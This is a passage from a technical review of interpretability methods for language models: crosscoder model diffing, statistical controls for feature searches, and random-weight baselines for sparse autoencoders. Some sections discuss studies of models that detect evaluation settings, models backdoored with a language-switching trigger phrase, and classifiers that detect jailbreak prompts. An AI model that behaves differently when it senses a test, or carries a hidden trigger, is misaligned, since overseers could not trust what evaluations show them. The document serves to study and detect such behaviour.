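| Decoupling example, two-feature solution | 0.75 | 0 |
| Decoupling example, three-feature solution | 0 | 0 |

These ratios can detect a direction, but that doesn't establish that the concept is present. A genuinely new feature can have a ratio above zero because its direction overlaps with that of something else in the text. Any component that all hidden states share also contributes to both sums. Minder and colleagues therefore compared the ratios of chat-only features with those of shared features instead of expecting exact zeros.

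### How many chat-only features survive

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, one L1 and one BatchTopK, on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including one with a medical fine-tune and one with a model trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many features have a Δ of at least 0.9 and how many of these are false, which Minder and colleagues define as having a ratio above 0.6.

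| Fine-tuned model | L1 | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

On Gemma's chat model, 1,044 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features pass this lenient test. If both ratios must be below 0.4, 201 features pass, and if both must be below 0.2, only 13 do. No natural gap separates real chat-only features from false ones, so the number that pass depends on the cutoff.

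The BatchTopK crosscoder has fewer features with an extreme Δ but more that pass Latent Scaling. Both ratios are below 0.4 for 979 of its features and below 0.2 for 301. The zeros in the last two rows of the table are weak evidence of accuracy, since a crosscoder that labels no features as specific to the fine-tuned model can't mislabel any that way. For the medical model, 158 BatchTopK features had both ratios below 0.6, and the cutoff on Δ missed all of them.

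The size of the problem also varies between L1 crosscoders. Minder and colleagues tested the 16,384-feature crosscoder released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which also compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. About 18% of its 265 chat-only features fell within the range typical of shared features, although many others showed signs of shrinkage. This crosscoder was trained without Gemma's chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and many chat-only features fire mainly on those markers.

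### Do the surviving features explain the chat model's behavior?

If a feature captures something that fine-tuning added, adding it to the base model's hidden state should make the output more like the chat model's. Minder and colleagues tested this on 512 chat conversations. They took the base model's hidden states, added the chat decoder's contributions for a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token predictions differed from those of the unmodified chat model. The baseline was the base model's hidden states with nothing added.

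For each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ and compared the top half with the bottom half. On the second to tenth tokens of the response, where the two models differ most, the top half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the same L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the best BatchTopK features on these early tokens.

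The L1 crosscoder found useful features, but Δ could not distinguish them from the artifacts. The test is good evidence for Latent Scaling because it uses the model's output, which Latent Scaling does not use to rank features.

The features still leave much of the difference unexplained. Using every feature in either crosscoder closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over full responses. The part of the hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the full-response gap than the reconstruction did. Replacing the base model's hidden states with the chat model's on template tokens alone did at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features, so much of the features' effect may come from acting on those few tokens.

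In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary SAE on the difference x_chat − x_base. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. They concluded that crosscoders may not be the best default for comparing models, even with BatchTopK.

### The opposite error

A crosscoder can also miss features that really are specific to one model. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. The crosscoder learns the shared feature instead because it lowers the total error by 1.2. When they selected active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling.

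Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found that this competition affects the exclusive features a crosscoder does learn. In their L1 crosscoders, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They reproduced the effect on artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but not with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096. When dictionary space is scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth including. They therefore reserved some features for shared concepts, giving them identical decoders for both models and a smaller sparsity penalty. This made the remaining exclusive features easier to interpret.

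Narrow fine-tuning makes misses more likely, because the change it causes contributes little to the total reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) therefore adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' hidden states without using shared features. Kassem and colleagues tested this method on ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. In all ten, it found a feature that passed their steering checks and fit the known change. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 succeeded on only four or five (the paper gives both numbers). The paper calls these failures false positives, but they are misses because the crosscoder failed to find a change known to exist.

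They also tested whether training creates model-specific features when the models don't differ, by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For every non-shared feature, one decoder's share of the two decoders' combined length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. But identical copies have identical hidden states, so the difference the method had to predict was exactly zero. Comparing two fine-tuning runs on the same data would be a harder test, because reruns produce different models even when the differences aren't meaningful.

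*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) assigns some features to each model before training and fixes the other model's decoder at zero for those features. Δ then can't be used as evidence that these features are exclusive, because the design forces it to its most extreme value. On artificial data, the method recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in an exclusive group.

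For real models, they needed a test that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They learned a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of that direction. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. The effects failed to transfer more often for the preassigned features than for the standard crosscoder's most extreme features. A poor linear map could also cause such a failure, so the result supports the claim that a feature is exclusive to one model but doesn't prove it.

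Grouping features can also hide those that only one model has. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), each unit of the crosscoder is a block of several numbers instead of one. In a test with artificial data, the crosscoder often put a feature found only in model A into the same block as one found only in model B. Both models' decoders then use that block, so it can look shared.

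A shuffled control can show how many exclusive features training produces by itself. In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) use crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods instead of models. They train a second crosscoder as a control, on data in which each position draws from a mix of all the conditions. They accept a split into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the control. They also use Latent Scaling to find features falsely labeled as specific and relabel them as shared. For two models, one could build the same control by randomly swapping the base and chat hidden states on each token.

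### How this differs from a threshold flip

Unlike a threshold flip, a false chat-only label doesn't depend on the input, because it comes from the decoder weights, which don't change after training. In the shrinkage example, the base decoder is zero on every token, however strongly the feature fires. Moving the threshold, leaving out borderline tokens or running new text through the models would not change the label. Detecting the error requires a measurement that doesn't rely on the base decoder, such as Latent Scaling, or a new crosscoder trained with a different penalty.

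A standard crosscoder also gives each feature a single activation shared by both models, so it cannot show a feature being active in one model and inactive in the other on the same token. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that they can't distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an existing concept that it uses in new contexts.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, propose a way around this. They studied a student model that learns from a teacher's scores on the student's own answers, and trained one crosscoder on the teacher and on the student before and after this training. To read one version of the student, they put its hidden state into both student inputs and keep the teacher's input fixed. If x and x′ are the hidden states before and after, a feature's pre-activation changes by

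(w_before + w_after) · (x′ − x)

so the crosscoder works like a frozen SAE for the student. Leaving one student input empty would be less reliable. The two versions' hidden states differ by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training determines the sum of the two encoders but barely constrains their difference.

In all three settings that Yu and colleagues studied, over 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%, and no feature belonged mainly to the trained student. But about one in ten of the features active on a given token changed. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a small reweighting of features that the student already had. Borderline features flipping in both directions would produce the same pattern, because the flips would largely cancel out in the firing rates. Reading each version separately therefore reintroduces the threshold problem, so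 it also needs a random-change control.

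## Does the difference hold on new data and against matched controls?

Anyone who searches thousands of features for differences between two conditions will find some, even if the conditions don't differ. If a researcher tests each of an SAE's 16,384 features at p < 0.01, about 164 will pass even when none of them responds to the condition.

Selecting the feature with the largest measured difference also overstates that difference. With 100 texts per condition, the standardized difference (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) has a standard error of 0.14. If no feature truly differed, the largest of 16,384 measured differences would typically be about four times that, or 0.56, which by convention counts as a medium effect. On new texts, that feature's difference would average zero. Selection inflates real differences too. If the true differences vary across features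 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top feature will typically measure about 0.69, but its true difference will average only 0.23. Correlations between features lower these figures somewhat but do not remove the problem.

### Separating the search from the test

The simplest remedy is to divide the texts into a discovery set and a confirmation set. The researcher searches the discovery set, writes down a short list of features and the planned test, and runs that test once on the confirmation set. Because the confirmation texts played no part in choosing the features, the selection does not inflate the estimate. If the list has ten features, the researcher also needs to correct for only ten tests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to choose features and a separate 1,755 to measure them.

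A researcher without enough text to split can instead correct for the number of features tested. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.01 by the 16,384 features, for a cutoff of about 0.0000006, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 1%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues used for selection, limits the share of false positives among the chosen features. If 500 features have p-values below 0.003, chance would account for about 49 of them, so a researcher who tolerates 10% false positives can keep all 500.

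A permutation test does not require assumptions about how activations are distributed. The researcher shuffles the condition labels among the texts, recomputes the difference for every feature, and records the largest difference. If the real labels gave a larger maximum than any of 999 shuffles, the p-value for the whole search is 1/1,000. Each shuffle repeats the full search, so the p-value accounts for the number of features and the correlations between them.

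Knockoffs are a more elaborate option. For each feature, the researcher generates a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the labels, and then fits one classifier to the originals and copies together. A feature's score is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to get a negative score as a positive one, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to 512 highly active features of a small model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. With a target of 10% false discoveries, it selected 129 features.

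The method cannot support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A feature with a near-duplicate in the dictionary can carry plenty of information about sentiment and still get a low score, because the classifier needs only one of the two. The 10% guarantee also requires the copies to match the features' distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, while SAE features are often exactly zero. The reported 77.4% accuracy comes from the training sentences, so a test on held-out reviews is still missing.

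### Why tokens don't count as separate examples

All of these methods assume independent examples, but tokens from the same text share a topic, an author and a format. If a share ρ of a feature's variance lies between texts, and each text has m tokens, the variance of the feature's average is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 texts of 200 tokens and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so the 20,000 tokens provide about as much information as 960 independent ones. A permutation test that shuffles tokens instead of texts will therefore give p-values that are far too small.

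Splitting by token also puts parts of the same article in both the discovery and confirmation sets, so a feature that responds to that article's subject will seem to replicate. Duplicate texts cause the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sound procedure for training classifiers on SAE features. It removes duplicates, including test texts that also appear in the training data. It also chooses the features again in each fold of cross-validation, using only the four fifths of the training data that the classifier trains on, so the fifth it predicts cannot influence the choice.

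### When every prompt comes from one template

Researchers often generate prompts from a template, changing only a name or a number. This is especially risky when a feature's pre-activations are close to its threshold. In the earlier worked example, the threshold is 2.0 and the mean pre-activations are 1.9 in condition A and 2.1 in condition B. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the feature fires on 2% of prompts in A and 98% in B. Prompts from a single template may vary that little, and held-out prompts from the same template will then reproduce this gap almost exactly.

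Suppose that changing the template shifts both means by the same amount, and that these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5. A template that adds 0.5 gives means of 2.4 and 2.6, and the feature fires on every prompt in both conditions. A template that subtracts 0.5 gives means of 1.4 and 1.6, and the feature never fires. The gap between the firing rates exceeds 50 percentage points only if the shift is within 0.1 of zero, which is true of about one template in six. Averaged over many templates, the firing rates are 42% and 58%.

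Searching thousands of features on one template makes this worse, because it tends to select features whose thresholds happen to lie between the two means for that template. The pre-activations better predict what will replicate, since in this example they differ by 0.2 in every template.

The template should therefore be the unit of analysis, and each template should appear in both conditions so that its offset cancels. With eight templates, there are 256 ways to swap the condition labels within templates, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/256, however many prompts each template produces.

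Guo and colleagues prove that if a set of prompts never varies the hidden state in some direction, no statistic computed from those prompts' activations and outputs can determine how the output would respond to a change in that direction. This applies to anything a template holds constant. Each group they evaluated had at most eleven prompts, so its hidden states could vary in at most ten directions out of thousands.

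### Controls that separate topic from format

New data doesn't help if it contains the same confound. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found an example in 2025 while comparing harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. One of the features that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. The feature would therefore have passed a test on held-out examples from the same two datasets.

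A matched control varies the property of interest while keeping the suspected confound fixed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses one to test claims that language models internally distinguish tests from real use. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests, but benchmark questions also differ in format, often with lettered answer options. Devbunova added two groups of prompts that break the link between format and purpose, and trained probes on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation".

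| Prompts | Correct answer | Probe trained on benchmark questions and user requests | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the format. Devbunova had matched the benchmark questions and user requests for length, so the probe was not using length to tell them apart. Rewriting the user requests in a formal, academic tone also had almost no effect.

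Devbunova takes the last column as evidence that the second probe learned the intended distinction. But the probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognize each group instead. Testing it on a fifth group, such as benchmark questions from a new source rewritten as casual messages, would help show which it learned.

SAE features show a similar pattern to these probes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares evaluation and deployment prompts in Gemma 3 1B and finds that most of the features with the largest differences correspond to formatting. For example, features aligned with the "evaluation" side of a probe responded to digits and capital letters. No feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's.

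One control group may not be enough. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger phrase of three Latin-looking words. A feature that fires on triggered prompts might respond to the trigger, to the target language or to any request for translation. The paper therefore compared the triggered prompts with both ordinary translation requests and random training text. Some features still separated the triggered prompts almost perfectly. Other Latin-looking phrases would be a useful third control, because neither comparison group is likely to contain many.

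The control texts should also be about as ordinary as the texts of interest. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) adds typos to GPT-2's input and finds that spurious features activate as the share of misspelled words rises. If one set of texts comes from hurried users and the other from edited articles, some of the differences in feature activation may come from spelling.

### Words that switch on "reasoning features"

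Ma and colleagues' study of supposed reasoning features, discussed at the start, shows that a confound can survive statistical correction. They compared 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and kept the 100 features with the largest standardized differences. Each candidate also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at p ≤ 0.01. The differences were therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test could not show what caused them.

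They repeated the search with two reasoning datasets, one of math problems and one of general questions. In six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, the two lists of top 100 features shared between 11 and 32. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so part of the pattern carried over, but most features on one list were missing from the other. This comparison is strict, because a feature can respond to reasoning in both datasets and still miss the top 100 in one. Measuring the first list's features directly on the second dataset would be fairer.

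For the token-insertion test described earlier, Ma and colleagues tried eight methods, including putting three of a feature's strongest tokens at the start of a web passage, scattering them through it, and inserting short phrases. They classified each feature by whichever method had the largest effect. A feature counted as responding to words if its average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

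The range of 45% to 90% given earlier covers the 14 main configurations, and across all 22 it is 43% to 96%. These figures include small effects, because a rise of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to count. In the main configurations, between 23% and 66% of candidates showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Taking the best of eight methods exaggerates the size of the effects but can't explain how common they were. With 500 passages per condition, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations is about three standard errors, so chance would produce a rise that large in fewer than 1% of features, even with eight attempts per feature.

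However, the comparison passages had nothing inserted. Any three out-of-place tokens might disturb the hidden states enough to activate some features. In one configuration, inserting tokens at the start of the passage worked best for 70% of features, so a fair control would insert three unrelated tokens in the same place.

For the features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. They took up to 20 such features from each main configuration, 248 in all. For each one, the search went as follows:

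1. Gemini saw the feature's top tokens and several passages that activated it, and proposed what the feature detects.
2. It wrote passages without reasoning that fit the proposal. One counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text.
3. It paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.
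4. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature.

None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One of them responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step descriptions. It fired on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts, but not on a reworded explanation of how to multiply large numbers.

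This is good evidence against labeling these features "reasoning", but the strictness of the test partly explains why none of the 248 survived. Many SAE features turn off under paraphrase, as the GPT-2 and Gemma experiments showed, so finding three paraphrases that silence a feature is not unusual. Some of the false positives also contain practical planning, which a reader might reasonably call reasoning. Running the same search on features with a well-established meaning, such as French text, would give a baseline survival rate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a cue word and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many features.

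### Twenty-six features and twenty new prompts

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) shows what a held-out replication can and can't establish. The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic while it answered everyday questions. For example, they might add the direction of a feature for cooking terms while the model explained how to organize a closet. In 7.4% of answers, the model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. In 3.8%, the restart also improved the answer.

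To find features involved in this, they collected one normal answer to each of 38 prompts, then shuffled the answers so that each was paired with the wrong prompt. A contrastive search found 26 features that distinguished the correct pairs from the mismatched ones. Ablating all 26 during steering lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, with almost 4,900 answers in each condition. Ablating random sets of 26 features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, gave a rate of 4.2%.

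The search did not use the restart rate, so picking the best of many features could not have inflated this drop in the usual way. But the search and the test used the same 38 prompts, so the effect might have been limited to them. McKenzie and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation on 20 new prompts about biology, history, economics, physics and literature. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

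| Features ablated | Answers | Restarts | Successful restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% (12 answers) |
| The 18 more active on mismatched pairs | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% (8 answers) |
| The 8 more active on correct pairs | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% (7 answers) |
| All 26 | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% (9 answers) |

McKenzie and colleagues describe the reduction in successful restarts as 30–45%. That range fits the two subsets, but ablating all 26 features reduced successful restarts by only about a quarter. This is close to the 27% reduction on the original prompts, so the effect held in both direction and size.

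The replication is weak evidence by itself, because it rests on a difference between 12 answers and 9. Detecting a fall from 5.0% to 3.8% with 80% power would take about 4,600 answers per condition. The three ablations also share one baseline, so an unusually high baseline count would make all three look effective. The replication did not include a random-feature control on the new prompts.

The evidence for the effect was stronger than the evidence for McKenzie and colleagues' original interpretation, that the 26 features were "off-topic detectors". If they were, only ablating the 18 features that were more active on mismatched pairs should reduce restarts, but ablating the other eight reduced them about as much. The counts are too small to compare the two groups closely, but they do not support the detector interpretation. Some of the features' automatic labels, such as "Document structure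 and formatting tokens", did not fit it either. After feedback from reviewers, McKenzie and colleagues adopted the more neutral term "self-correction-associated latents".

Another control suggests that the model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart its answer, because reading off-topic text can be enough. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases when given the beginning of an off-topic answer, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts.

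### Classifiers on unseen jailbreaks

Held-out data can also come from a deliberately different source. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published such a test on Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers to recognize harmful requests, including those hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Four jailbreaks appeared in the training data and two others only in the final test, which also used different datasets. To make the task harder, they included requests that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text.

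An ordinary linear probe on the hidden state handled the new jailbreaks better than classifiers built on a few SAE features. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new data, where 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature did not fit even the training data well, and about 20 features together were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected the SAE classifiers to do best on the new jailbreaks, because a short list of meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns.

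Part of the gap came from what the SAE failed to reconstruct. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the full hidden state when both were tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. Testing only on a held-out split of the familiar data would have missed almost all of this loss. Continuing the SAE's training on chat conversations reduced the loss on the new data to 0.039.

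This result, along with similar findings elsewhere, led the team to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. But SAEs had also improved the comparison, because the team used SAE features to find formatting differences like the question marks and removed them before training either kind of classifier. They note that the linear probe would otherwise presumably have learned those differences too. A year later, Devbunova's standard probe did learn formatting differences of this kind.

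*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) identifies a mathematical reason that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. Suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional hidden state. A probe is trained to detect concept 1 on texts that contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3. It easily separates the two kinds of text with a boundary halfway between them. But a text that contains concepts 1 and 3 falls exactly on that boundary, so the probe cannot detect concept 1.

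We can still recover the concepts if we know that each text contains at most two, because concepts 1 and 3 are the only pair that can produce that hidden state with positive amounts of each. Sparse coding uses this by searching for the best short combination separately for each input. In the paper's experiments, it recovered the underlying concepts, while SAEs, which compute their features in a single pass, failed on new combinations, as did linear probes.

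## Does an interpretable feature have to reflect something the model learned?

Even when held-out texts confirm that a feature fires on a particular name or on legal language, the model may not have learned to represent these things. Text has its own structure, such as recurring words, and a network that gives each word a fixed vector carries that structure into its hidden states before any training. An SAE also has so many features that some will match a human concept by chance. Researchers therefore compare SAE features with features from models, or SAEs, that have learned little or nothing.

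### How a label gets its score

A language model labels a feature from passages that activate it, and a "judge" model then uses the label to predict where the feature fires in other passages. In detection scoring, the judge predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature fires on highlighted tokens. Both scores run from about 0.5 for guessing to 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. In the SAEs with about 32,000 features, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8.

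A high score means that the label predicts activations well on a test set where half the passages activate the feature. The feature may be much rarer in ordinary text. Suppose it activates on 1 passage in 100, and a judge using the label is right 90% of the time, both on passages that activate the feature and on passages that don't. In 1,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 9 of the 10 that activate the feature and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so 92% of the flagged passages are false alarms.

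Sampling passages at random would avoid this problem but could miss the tokens on which a rare feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain neither about 90% of the time, so it would usually fail to show that a label mentioning only Socrates is incomplete.

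An average that counts every feature equally can also mislead, because it can be high even when the most heavily used features have poor labels. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently firing features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were systematically less interpretable than the rest.

### Features from a model with random weights

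In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model came in five versions, which differ in their weights and embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

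| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
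| Control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomized results differed more in the smallest models. Standard measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for the two versions.

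The control shows that the scores depend on a consistent link between each token and its vector. It keeps the trained weights but removes that link, and the scores collapse. The randomized versions have no trained layers, but they keep the link. At layer 20 of a fully re-randomized model, for example, one feature's strongest activations were on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The network had turned the same input token into similar hidden states each time, without having learned anything about these names. The SAEs for the largest model have 262,144 features, about five times the number of tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, so they have enough for one per token.

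The same argument applies to any sparse structure in the input. Suppose an input vector is

x = Dz + noise

where z is a list of numbers, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the directions they scale. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE could still recover it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps can make data look sparser, even when the input is Gaussian noise. They did not determine whether this effect or the sparsity already in the input matters more in language models.

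Similar average scores do not make the trained model's features spurious, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that they do. Suppose 90% of the features in each SAE respond to single tokens and score 0.95. The other 10% are abstract features that score 0.8 in the trained model, and incoherent features that score 0.6 in the random model. The averages are 0.935 and 0.915, which are nearly equal even though only the trained model has any abstract features.

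Heap and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these broad features also had high scores. In the randomized models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, and labels tended to fit broader features less well.

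Some automated measures can distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Its discovery score was 0.801 for the trained Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.608 for the same model with random weights. The paper attributes the random model's excess over 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers.

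### SAEs with parts frozen at random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
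- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They report that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing test picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and measures how accurately that feature classifies them. The causal editing test replaces some of the feature values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit changes one fact, such as the country, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

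The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the hidden states' variance that the reconstruction captures.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
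| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. Across three combinations of model and layer, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with only three seeds each. The trained SAE usually scores higher, though often by a small margin.

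The baselines also differ in how random they are. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each feature should fire, and the interpretability and probing tests measure those firing patterns. A soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about directions. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Gemma's hidden state has 2,304 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and a feature that reaches 0.6 is far more closely aligned with its target than chance would allow. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of being able to match a given true feature, but their calculation is for an exact match.

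The frozen encoder is the strictest test of firing patterns, because each feature responds to a random direction in the hidden state. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE had an average score of 0.90. But the frozen encoder's best features still had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", so sensible labels on a few hand-picked features are weak evidence that SAE training worked.

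Some of the close matches on causal editing are uninformative. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines 0.491 to 0.509. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE had zero explained variance and probing at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.73 at layer 12 is better evidence that an SAE can support edits while its decoder directions stay close to random ones.

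### Recovering features that are known to exist

We don't know which features an SAE should find in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional hidden states from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features, let the right number be active at a time, and counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

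When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions, and JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka did little better. All three still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so recovering them was possible. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the explained variance was about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

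These results show that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. They don't show that 91% or more of the features in a real SAE are wrong, because the artificial directions are random and activate independently, while concepts in text are related. TopK's advantage may not hold in real models either. On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK came about as close to the trained SAE as frozen versions of the other designs.

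### Do SAEs from different seeds agree?

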